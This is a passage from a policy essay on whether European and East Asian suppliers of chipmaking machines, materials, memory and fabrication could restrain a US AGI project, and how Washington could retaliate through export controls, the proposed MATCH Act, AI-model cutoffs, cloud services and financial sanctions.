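A halt in servicing would affect chip production sooner than a halt in sales, because it would affect machines already making chips. EUV machines need a lot of servicing. The investor newsletter *Inside ASML* reports from a visit to the company that they run only 80–85% of the time, compared with over 95% for DUV machines. Dylan describes some of the work as a craft and says engineers learn to replace the wiring around the light source's nozzle only by doing it. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales.

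The Netherlands has much more leverage here than Germany. The German company TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to do more than 95% of the service work on its lasers and keeps spare parts on site. If Germany alone stopped helping, ASML's engineers could keep doing that work until the parts ran out.

ASML also keeps spare parts close to its customers' machines and meets over 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, according to its *Customer support* page. In an embargo, these local stocks would help the target. A factory could run on them for a while, especially if its government prevented ASML from removing the parts. Some of the engineers might also stay on, whatever the Dutch government told ASML.

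Nobody knows how long a chip factory would last without foreign maintenance. The best evidence comes from China, where the United States has tried to stop foreign companies from maintaining chipmaking tools. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) reported that the Dutch government was expected to let licences for servicing ASML's best DUV machines expire at the end of the year. It also reported that the United States had already barred its own toolmakers from servicing their most advanced equipment there. *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* (Tom's Hardware) warned that the ASML machines might become inoperable by 2025.

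They seem to have lasted longer than that. Rhodium Group describes China's output of advanced chips as growing in 2026 and estimates that Chinese factories could make enough processors for at least 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027. But the cutoff has not been complete. Rhodium Group also writes that the Chinese factories still rely heavily on foreign companies to maintain their tools, and that the US Congress is considering a bill to make the Netherlands and Japan stop those companies from doing so.

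Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access*, expects that the equipment would wear down without servicing while its owner fought "a sort of rearguard action". That fits what has happened so far. EUV machines would probably decline faster than the DUV machines in China, because they break down more often and fewer people can repair them. Even so, a partner that stopped servicing would probably have to wait at least months for a large effect.

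ASML may also be able to act immediately. Evertiq's *ASML*, a 2024 news item, relays a Bloomberg report that the company told the Dutch government it could remotely disable its EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. This would put machines already installed in factories out of use, which an ordinary export ban cannot do. If the Dutch government ordered it after an American defection, TSMC could not start any new wafers that needed EUV, and the last wafers already in the factory would be finished within about six months.

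The order would also cut off every phone and computer maker that relies on those factories, and it would devastate Taiwan, which would have done nothing wrong. A government unwilling to lose ASML's Asian sales seems very unlikely to give such an order. A customer worried about one could try to disconnect its machines from ASML beforehand, but it would then lose the company's support.

### Could Europe halt AI progress?

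Some commentators argue that Europe could halt AI progress by banning exports of EUV machines and the German optics inside them. They concede that existing machines would run for a while, but argue that AI chip production would eventually stop without new machines or repairs.

A ban on chipmaking equipment would eventually stop chip production if it included parts and service and covered Taiwan and South Korea. A ban on new machines alone might never stop it. ASML says about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past thirty years are still in use. With proper care, their owners could keep them running for many more years, so output would level off instead of falling.

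Treating Europe as one actor, as this argument does, is also too simple. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that export control is a national power under EU law. The Dutch government would have to decide whether to withhold the machines, and the German government whether to withhold the mirrors and lasers.

The weakest part of the case for a European cutoff is the link from chips to AI progress. If the factories stopped, American companies would still have most of the world's AI compute, and they could use it to train new models and find more efficient methods. They would fall increasingly behind where they would have been, which might be barely noticeable over six months but would be a severe punishment over three or four years. Europe could probably stop the growth of AI compute if it was willing to wreck its most valuable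 company, but it could not make a leader that already had AGI stop using it.

### Japanese materials and tools

A chip factory builds a chip in layers. For each one, it deposits a material on the wafer, coats it with photoresist, prints the pattern, develops it, etches away the unwanted material and strips off the remaining resist. The whole process can have more than a thousand steps and need up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

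Chip factories use up wafers and photoresist every day, so Japan could affect production much sooner by withholding them than ASML could by refusing to deliver new machines. Photoresist is especially promising to withhold because it keeps for only months, which limits how much a factory can stockpile. A government expecting an embargo could store wafers much more easily.

Five firms make 90% of the world's silicon wafers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints. The two largest, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. The United States has some wafer production, but its new plant in Texas belongs to GlobalWafers of Taiwan. Rhodium Group says the United States and its allies together have a monopoly on photoresist. Most of the suppliers are Japanese, particularly for the resists that EUV requires. The American company Qnity, formerly part of DuPont, also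 makes photoresist and would be the natural starting point for replacing Japanese supply.

More money would not solve the problem at once, because chipmakers have to test a new resist or wafer thoroughly before using it to make expensive chips. Switching to a supplier that already makes something similar might take several months to a year or so. Building a new plant for the finest grades would take longer.

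Japan would lose less by withholding photoresist than the Netherlands would by stopping ASML's sales. Photoresist costs a factory very little compared with the value of the chips it helps to make, so Japan could do great harm for each yen of lost sales. In the game's terms, Japan's trade loss *c* is small and the leader's loss *L* is large. But as with ASML, it would be hard to target only the leader. The Japanese suppliers' main customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, and a ban that exempted those countries would not affect most of the leader's chips.

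Japan's chipmaking machines give it less leverage than its chemicals. American companies hold most of the market for machines that deposit and etch materials and control the process, according to an older SemiAnalysis piece, *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. These companies could replace many of the machines that Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, sells.

China's experience suggests that this kind of replacement takes years rather than decades. Rhodium Group reports that the Chinese firm Naura, which makes nearly every type of tool except lithography machines, overtook Tokyo Electron in the Chinese market at the end of 2025. From mid-2024, sales by China's five largest toolmakers grew by an average of 36% a year, while sales in China by the five leading foreign firms shrank slightly.

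A factory cannot make up for the loss of one machine by having a strong supplier of another. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* explains that a factory needs a complete production line that it has tested as a whole, together with engineers and spare parts. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV printing. If Japan withheld only those machines, the Dutch and American machines used before and after them would sit idle.

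### Taiwan's factories

Fabrication is the strongest input a partner could withhold, because an embargo on finished processors takes effect as soon as shipments stop. *Artificial Intelligence* puts Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge processor fabrication at 92%. That figure comes from a 2021 source and leaves out the factories TSMC has since opened in Arizona, so Taiwan's present share is probably somewhat lower.

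Taiwan's hold on packaging may be even firmer. In TSMC's CoWoS method, the processor and its memory sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon, and fine wiring in that slice carries data between them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, finds no alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale or yield (the share of finished units that work). TSMC's first Arizona factory had no CoWoS plant next to it when it began volume production in late 2024, and AI chips made there in 2025 still had to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

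Intel is the main American substitute. It makes advanced processors in the United States and has its own packaging methods. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that Intel also bought ASML's first EXE:5200B, a newer and more precise kind of EUV machine. But Intel could not quickly take over Nvidia's orders, because engineers design a chip for one company's manufacturing process, and moving it to another usually takes a year or more of redesign and testing. Intel would also need far more factory space than it has. Replacing even half of what Taiwan supplies would probably take until the end of the decade.

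*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could halt global AI chip production if necessary, because so few factories make the chips. That conclusion applies to governments enforcing a treaty with the cooperation of the countries where the factories are. In a dispute with the United States, halting production would depend almost entirely on Taiwan.

Taiwan has more to lose than any other partner. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, so an embargo would ruin the company's business. Worse, Taiwan counts on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion, so the harm from retaliation (*r* in the game) could include the end of its self-government. Very little that an AGI agreement could offer Taiwan would be worth this risk.

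Taiwan might change its mind about the embargo if it expected to lose American protection whether or not it joined. The United States has a reason to defend Taiwan partly because it needs Taiwanese chips, and a leader with AGI and enough factories of its own might no longer need them. But Taiwan would have to be very sure of losing protection before acting, and by then an embargo might be too late to matter. It might also conclude that a leader with a decisive advantage could protect it from China more easily than before.

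MacAskill's plan makes Taiwan even less likely to participate. Taiwan would not be a founder, so the partners would be asking the country in the greatest danger to enforce a treaty in which it has one of the smallest shares.

If Taiwan did not consent, the other partners could still stop its chip factories, but only by withholding machines, parts and photoresist. This would work slowly and would hurt Taiwan before it hurt the United States.

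### South Korea's memory

South Korea could stop production of high-end AI processors almost as quickly as Taiwan could, because TSMC cannot finish them without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Rhodium Group estimates that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have roughly 85% of the HBM market and the American company Micron has the other 15%. *Artificial Intelligence* gives the market a concentration score of 4,174, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. The score is the sum of the squared percentage market shares, so if both sources describe the same market, SK Hynix has about 55% and Samsung about 30%.

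Micron could not fill the gap soon. In the example with 100 units of compute, suppose South Korea stopped exporting HBM and everything Micron made went into processors for the leader. The leader could add about 15 units in the first year instead of the planned 100. If Micron doubled its output in the second year, the leader would have 145 units after two years instead of 400. Micron also makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, so those governments could stop even this supply if they joined the embargo.

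The United States' ban on selling HBM to China has already shown that withholding it works. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese developers have since had to rely on limited stockpiles and wait for local production. Rhodium expects memory to limit China's output of AI chips even if Chinese factories make enough processors. American companies could also use a stockpile to delay the effect of an embargo, but they would have to build it first, and they are already using all the HBM they can buy.

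AI companies have bought so much HBM that memory in general is in short supply. According to ASML, demand for both ordinary working memory and storage chips exceeded supply by the end of 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had moved production from ordinary memory to HBM, which pushed up the price of ordinary memory. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive told investors that leading chipmakers expected demand for their products to exceed supply until at least 2028, Tom's Hardware reports.

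The shortage increases South Korea's leverage in two ways. A customer that lost its Korean supplier couldn't replace it, because no other company has spare capacity. The embargo would also cost South Korea less than it would without a shortage, because SK Hynix and Samsung could switch some of their factories back to ordinary memory and sell it at high prices. They would still lose a lot of money, because HBM earns more, but they would keep some of the revenue from those factories.

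South Korea could also make MacAskill's second threat, to supply China instead. Most partners have little that China both lacks and urgently wants for AI, but Huawei needs HBM. A leader racing China might worry more about this than about losing its own deliveries. But the threat would be extremely dangerous for South Korea to make. American troops help defend it against North Korea, and Washington would regard selling HBM to China as close to changing sides. South Korea has a large army and is less exposed than Taiwan, but it would still risk its main alliance over a dispute about AI.

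### Production moves to the United States

High prices encourage chipmakers to build factories, so the shortage will eventually end. Analysts cited by TrendForce expect Samsung and SK Hynix to expand over the next one or two years. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's sales of memory-making equipment should rise by about 75% in 2026. Once those machines are producing, customers will be able to replace a lost supplier more easily.

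Some of the new capacity will be in the United States. SK Hynix announced a plant in Indiana in 2024 to stack and package HBM, with mass production planned for the second half of 2028. Micron expects to start making memory at a new factory in Idaho in 2027. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips (2-nanometre and beyond) would eventually be in Arizona, and it plans to package chips there too.

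Suppose that factories in the United States could supply 30% of the leader's new chips and kept growing with demand. Under an import embargo, the leader would add 30 units in the first year and 60 in the second. It would have 190 units after two years, compared with 100 without domestic factories. That is less than half of the 400 it would have had in peacetime, but a government hoping to win a short race might find it good enough.

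Sales of lithography machines roughly indicate how quickly chip production is moving to the United States, because a factory orders them well before it makes its first chip. The United States accounted for about an eighth of ASML's total sales in 2025 and 13% of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. If it gets a similar share of the 65 EUV machines planned for 2026, after adjusting for China, which may not buy any, it would receive eight to eleven, roughly enough for one processor factory. Taiwan and South Korea together are buying almost five times as much equipment as the United States. Unless this pattern changes, most of the world's advanced chips will still come from East Asia at the end of the decade.

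The new plants will also depend on imports for years. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana would need memory chips to stack. Unless the company also makes those chips in the United States, South Korea could soon stop the plant by blocking their export, even if Washington took it over.

As factories move to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea will gradually lose the ability to stop the leader's chips at the border. The Netherlands and Japan will lose much less leverage, because a factory in Arizona needs the same lithography machines, spare parts and photoresist as one in Taiwan. A Dutch ban on sales to the United States would not affect most of the leader's chip production today, but in ten years it might. Even now, a ban could slow construction of the American factories, which would let Taiwan and South Korea keep their leverage for longer. The Dutch government could do this without losing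 ASML's Asian customers, but it would have to act while the United States was still honoring the agreement.

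## How could the United States strike back?

If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling machines to American chipmakers, the United States could respond under existing laws. It has spent years controlling what foreign companies may sell to China, and it could use the same rules to restrict ASML's sales to other customers. It could also retaliate outside the chip industry, because its allies depend on it for cloud computing, payments in dollars and defence. In the game, all of these measures count towards *r*, the harm a partner suffers from retaliation. Washington would presumably start with the ones that hurt Americans least.

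### How American export controls reach foreign machines

Most export controls apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them. The United States also claims control, through two legal routes, over many goods that foreign companies make and sell abroad.

Under the usual form of the de minimis rule, a foreign product comes under US export controls if controlled American parts, software and technology make up more than 25% of its value. Suppose ASML sold a machine for €60 million that contained €9 million of such content. The share would be 15%, so ASML would not need an American licence. If the United States lowered the threshold to 0%, a single controlled part would bring the machine under US controls.

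The usual threshold once kept Washington from using the rule to block a sale it wanted to stop. In 2018 the Dutch government approved the export of ASML's EUV technology to China. The machine had too little American content to fall under the rule, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed in 2019, before ASML had exported any EUV machines to China (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*).

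The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on how a product was made, whatever its American share. It works in four steps:

1. A company outside the United States makes a product using American technology or software, or in a factory that relies on American equipment. Recent versions also cover products that contain a chip made in this way.
2. The company wants to sell the product to a country, company or factory that the rule covers.
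3. It must then ask the US Commerce Department for a licence, even if no American has any part in the sale.
4. Commerce can refuse. If the company sells anyway, the United States can fine it, prosecute its managers or forbid American firms to supply it.

The last step makes the rule effective abroad. ASML needs American suppliers and customers, so no Dutch court has to enforce the rule. In 2020 the United States used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, although neither company is American.

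### The American parts of a Dutch machine

ASML would find it very hard to build a machine beyond the reach of these rules. The light source in every EUV machine comes from Cymer, a company ASML owns in San Diego. Dylan adds that ASML's tools for finding defects with electron beams come from San Jose, and that its largest research base outside Europe is in Connecticut. The machines also contain many chips that American companies designed with American software. Replacing the light source would not free ASML from the rules if it still needed those chips.

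The US government helped create its own dependence on ASML. In 1996 Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for EUV research, and Intel formed a consortium to continue the work. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, but ASML was allowed in. ASML's European consortium merged with Intel's in 1999, and in 2001 ASML finished buying Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company. ASML then became the only lithography company with access to the American patents, which it licensed from the Energy Department.

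Dylan counts this licence among Washington's sources of leverage over ASML, but it probably gives less leverage now. American patents last 20 years from the date of application, so those from the research of the late 1990s should mostly have expired. ASML's operations in San Diego give Washington more leverage than the licence does.

If the United States stopped shipping light sources to the Netherlands, ASML could not finish any new EUV machines. This would in effect impose the worldwide halt in sales that would be too damaging for the Dutch government to order itself. The halt would also eventually harm American AI companies, since TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung would receive no new machines. But ASML would be harmed first, and a leader that already had AGI might not care much about the chips it would have received two years later.

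Cymer's San Diego plant would also give the United States some protection if the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing machines. Its engineers know the light source, one of the parts that need the most maintenance, and Washington could order the plant to keep supplying spares. But the engineers could not repair the German mirrors or the rest of the machine, so this would probably only keep the machines running for a while longer.

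### What the rule cannot do

The United States can use the FDPR to block a sale but not to force one. When the rule covers an ASML machine bound for China, the company needs American as well as Dutch permission. A machine bound for a factory in Arizona needs only Dutch permission, which Washington cannot use the FDPR to grant. *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*, an explainer from ASML's regional broadcaster, Omroep Brabant, makes the related point that the American rules add restrictions to Dutch law but do not overrule it.

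Washington could still use the rule to punish a Dutch refusal by barring ASML from selling to anyone else until it supplies Intel. The credibility of this threat depends on which sales the United States would block. American AI companies need the machines in Taiwan and South Korea, so blocking those sales would add to the damage from the Dutch embargo. Blocking sales to China would do Americans little harm, and many in Congress want to do it anyway.

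The obvious way for the United States to retaliate is therefore to target ASML's sales to China, which were about €9.5 billion in 2025, or 29.1% of the company's total. Of the possible responses, this would do the least harm to the United States. It would cost ASML more than twice as much as a Dutch ban on sales to American customers, which would put only €4.1 billion at risk.

But Washington can threaten this only while ASML still has Chinese sales to lose. If the United States banned those sales for other reasons, the Netherlands would have less to fear from the rule in a later dispute about AGI, and Washington would have to use measures that also hurt Americans.

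The United States could also use the rule against MacAskill's second threat, in which partners supply China instead. South Korea could not legally sell HBM to Huawei without an American licence, because Korean factories use American tools. A Korean government willing to break with Washington could ignore the rule, but SK Hynix and Samsung would then risk losing those tools and their American customers.

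### The talks over DUV machines

The 2022–2024 talks between the United States and the Netherlands are the most direct test of whether a chokepoint restrains the United States. The United States wanted ASML to stop selling China its immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water and can make fairly advanced chips. Because ASML dominates lithography, the Netherlands should have been better placed than any other middle power to use a chokepoint against the United States.

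Both governments sorted the machines by overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine lines up each new pattern with the one beneath it (lower is better).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking tools to China and asks its allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
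| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for the most accurate machines (overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less) |
| October 2023 | The United States lowers the de minimis threshold to 0% for less accurate machines (above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres) going to advanced Chinese factories |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences that had let ASML keep shipping some of its best DUV machines |
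| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires its own licences for the less accurate machines, so ASML no longer needs American ones |
| December 2024 | The United States uses the FDPR to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

Dylan's interviews suggest that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure. One former American official said that the United States was "forcing them to". What the Dutch got in return is less clear.

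The Dutch seem to have got Washington to restrict American companies too. They had complained for years that American machines for depositing and etching materials helped Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV. The October 2022 controls put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, Lam Research most of all. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, described them as a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear some of the cost. Van der Lugt gives a less generous account, in which Washington left etching out of the October controls until Dutch companies complained, but in both accounts Dutch objections had some effect.

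ASML also gained time. The Dutch controls came five months after the deal, and in September 2023 the Dutch government gave the company licences to keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 may have been convenient for the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice.

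Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* notes that the American chip rules would not be effective without ASML, which is a reason to expect such gains. Washington did need ASML to comply, but it did not need the Dutch government to agree, because it could reach ASML through the de minimis rule.

Dylan thinks the Dutch gains were smaller than they look, for two reasons. First, the United States would not have adopted the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking, so they were not mainly a favour to the Dutch. Second, the two governments had settled the timetable in January 2023, so the later delay was part of the plan. The second reason is less convincing, because the Dutch could have used their leverage to get a slow timetable.

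The extra shipments are better evidence of the limits of Dutch leverage, because a country cannot use a chokepoint very well if the company that owns it has different aims. The shipments ended soon after American officials found out about them. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. Rutte also reprimanded him, and the Dutch government, which had not expected ASML to sell so many machines to China, revoked the licences in January. According to one American official, Wennink had responded to American criticism by blaming the Dutch government.

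The October 2023 rule is also strong evidence against Dutch leverage. The Dutch government decided in June which machines to restrict, and four months later Washington extended the restrictions to older machines that van der Lugt calls ASML's cash cows. She says Washington also brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. The Netherlands took back control of the licences in 2024, but only by adopting the American restrictions.

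### Why Washington held back

The United States could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) against ASML from the start. One former official told Dylan that this would have been "very easy", and another compared the rule to a pistol lying on the table. Several regretted not going further or acting sooner.

The former American officials told Dylan that they had waited mainly because they valued the alliance. Biden had promised to repair America's alliances, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, has said that he preferred working with allies to coercing them. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts. None of the former officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay. When asked about it, several interviewees found it hard to imagine or doubted that the Dutch would benefit overall.

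The worry about redesigned products deserves more attention than Dylan gives it. ASML would redesign its products for business reasons, so the Dutch government would not have to threaten anyone or commit to a trade war. Over ten or fifteen years, this could weaken the FDPR a good deal. Redesign would be too slow to punish a defection after AGI, but partners could start on it beforehand, and American officials already take the prospect seriously.

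Dylan's essay does not give the number of interviews, so it is hard to judge how widely the officials' views were shared. The essay is a preview of a longer paper, which does not seem to have appeared yet. Dylan signs only with his first name, but he is probably Dylan Rogers of the UK AI Security Institute. Rogers's entry in the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26* has matching details and says he planned to study the geopolitics of emerging technologies at Harvard. Nathalie van Veen's student thesis at Leiden University also uses interviews with officials. She proposes that a critical company such as ASML adds to a small state's own power but reduces the power it gets from acting with others.

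The officials were also recalling events from a few years earlier, and may have forgotten a risk that never materialised. Having served in the Biden administration, they also have an obvious reason to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies rather than fear of them. But they regret having been too gentle, which makes it less likely that they secretly feared the Dutch.

The talks were about China, on which the two governments partly agreed. The Dutch were already taking a harder view of China, and the Netherlands stood to lose some sales and some control over its own export policy. In the game's terms, *v* was small, while *c* and *r* could have been enormous. Starting a trade war with the United States to keep selling older machines to China would have made no sense. American officials were right to ignore the possibility, but we can't infer from this case whether chokepoints give leverage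 when the stakes are higher.

Both sides would have more at stake in a joint AGI project, so one case about DUV machines cannot show what the Dutch would do after a defection. It is better evidence of what Washington would expect them to do. The leader's decision depends on *p*, its own estimate of the chance of punishment. The officials who ran these talks seem to have thought that chance was close to zero, and their successors will probably start with the same estimate.

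### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering whether to stop the president from choosing restraint. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would require allies that make chipmaking tools, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to match American restrictions on China.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two kinds of restriction. The first is a ban on selling immersion DUV machines to any customer in China. Under the second, officials would normally refuse licences to sell equipment, spare parts or technical support to any factory or subsidiary of five Chinese companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. This includes support for machines the companies already own.

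Servicing is a major point of disagreement because the Netherlands and Japan still let their toolmakers maintain equipment in advanced Chinese factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Without ASML's maintenance, yields in those factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If maintenance stopped, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* expects the machines to pass to a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

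Allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they failed, the United States would apply its own, which Casteels writes would reach any machine with even one American component or piece of software. The Senate version would allow one extension of up to 90 days. Before acting, officials would have to certify that the ally had not complied, that diplomatic efforts had been exhausted and that more delay would cause serious harm. The House version would set a 240-day limit from the start and would not let the president accept allied rules that fall short.

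Amuse on X argues that this would weaken President Trump's bargaining position. He can already tighten controls and offer allies concessions for their cooperation, and in the newsletter's view Congress should not tell him beforehand which offers he may accept. By Schelling's reasoning, though, the loss of choice could make the threat stronger. The Dutch might hope to talk a president out of using the FDPR, as they more or less did with Biden, but they could not do so if the law required him to use it. The drawback is that the United States would have to carry out the threat if the Dutch refused, even if it preferred a compromise. The Senate's certification steps leave the president some discretion, so the commitment would not be complete.

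Estimates of the cost to ASML vary widely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual figure of $1–1.5 billion for lost service revenue, but estimates that up to $9 billion of total Chinese sales is at risk. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. At 2025 sales levels, the lost revenue would be almost €5 billion. His figures probably include lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would not buy if nobody could maintain them.

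The cost is already falling as China buys less. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects the Chinese share of its sales to drop to about 20% in 2026. China could raise the cost by retaliating. Under decrees issued in 2026, Beijing can severely punish a foreign company that abandons a contract because another country's sanctions require it, so ASML might have to choose which government to disobey.

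By mid-November 2026, the Dutch government had called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable". On 25 November its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was trying to stop the bill. The next day the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked Congress not to adopt it in its present form, as Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reports.

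The EU joined the dispute on 30 November, when its trade ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told him that allies should agree on controls and not impose them on each other. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told journalists that the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt companies like ASML, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

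Forissier also told Bloomberg that all the EU's instruments remained available but that France would not react impulsively, as reported in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 2 December Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity with a member under economic pressure.

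None of them publicly threatened to withhold ASML's machines from the United States. Omroep Brabant's *EU steunt Nederland in strijd tegen Amerikaanse 'Anti-ASML-wet'* reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, and Šefčovič both declined to say what the EU would do if the bill passed, and that the EU wants to avoid escalation. Wennink, who has since left ASML, thinks Europe should have been firmer much earlier and told the Americans to keep their hands off the company, though it did not need to use ASML against anyone.

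Congress had not voted on the bill by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 36 to 8 in April, and its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, one of its main sponsors, said it expected this. The Dutch broadcaster reported that a vote was likely at the end of the second week of December. Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump a few days later at the G20 summit in Miami, but Sjoerdsma was not hopeful.

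If Congress passes the bill, the Netherlands will have lost another dispute with Washington over DUV machines. ASML would also have much less reason to fear the FDPR, because it would already have lost its Chinese immersion sales and service contracts. The United States could still threaten to cut off ASML's Taiwanese and Korean customers, but doing so would hurt American companies as well.

### Cutting off AI models

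The United States can also withhold AI models quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models immediately for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

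Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

The stated reason was national security, not punishment of allies. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same software flaws and called the order a misunderstanding, but the company complied. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and access returned the next day.

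On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, while foreign users, including close allies, were still waiting for access. The selected organisations were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The most worrying part for the partners in a joint project is the speed. An embargo on chipmaking machines could not have a comparable effect in an afternoon. The United States did not need a new law, a court order or the company's agreement that the danger was real. A partner that used the leader's models in its hospitals, banks and armed forces could lose them before it had decided how to respond to a defection.

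Washington's order deprived its own citizens of the models for more than two weeks, but this does not make the threat much less credible, because most of the harm to Americans came from the order's wording. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, since a foreign student in Texas and an American tourist in Amsterdam are hard to tell apart online. An order aimed at the Netherlands would only require the company to block Dutch customers, which it could do quite well from billing addresses and business accounts.

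Companies are also likely to get better at checking nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for doing so. Each developer that adopts such controls would reduce the harm the next cutoff does to Americans.

The episode is much weaker evidence of how badly a cutoff would hurt. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few users can have come to depend on it, and users could go back to older models. Losing access after two or three years of reliance would hurt more.

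### Cloud services, finance and defence

Dylan attributes Dutch weakness mainly to the United States' escalation dominance. He uses the political scientist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the arrangements within which other countries do business. A country with structural power can respond to a threat to the supply of one product by changing the terms on which its opponent gets many others.

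American dominance is less clear within the chip industry than this suggests. The Dutch can withhold the machines, but the United States can respond by withholding the machines' light sources or blocking the sales that pay for the machines. Each government can severely damage an industry that both need. The American advantage grows when the dispute spreads beyond that industry.

The dispute could spread to cloud computing. American companies provide two-thirds of the EU's cloud services, according to CSIS's 2025 paper *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*. The paper describes a hypothetical confrontation over Greenland in which Washington tells those companies to cut off Denmark. A modern government could hardly function for a week without its email, records and payment systems. The paper also describes how Washington might use the FDPR and financial sanctions to force the Netherlands to end all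 exports of chipmaking tools to China.

European customers may get some warning. CSIS mentions recent statements that cloud services would keep running for at least six months after an order to shut them down. Microsoft has pledged to keep backup data in Switzerland and to go to court if any government orders it to stop its European operations. These promises are useful in an ordinary dispute but would be hard to keep against a determined US government. The June 2026 order took effect at once, and Anthropic complied while disputing the reason for it.

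A cloud cutoff would also be expensive for the United States. European companies and governments would leave American providers as soon as they could, and customers elsewhere would worry about being cut off too. CSIS therefore considers it a far bigger escalation than tariffs. Washington would be reluctant to cut off cloud services over DUV machines, but after a defection it might expect to need those customers much less.

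Financial sanctions could be narrower. The United States can forbid Americans from dealing with a company and threaten to punish foreign banks that keep serving it. Since most large banks need access to dollars, they tend to drop the company whatever their own governments think. Sanctions on ASML would make it hard for the company to pay suppliers or collect money from customers. They would also disrupt TSMC and Intel, so Washington might prefer to sanction Dutch officials or a bank that American chipmakers don't need.

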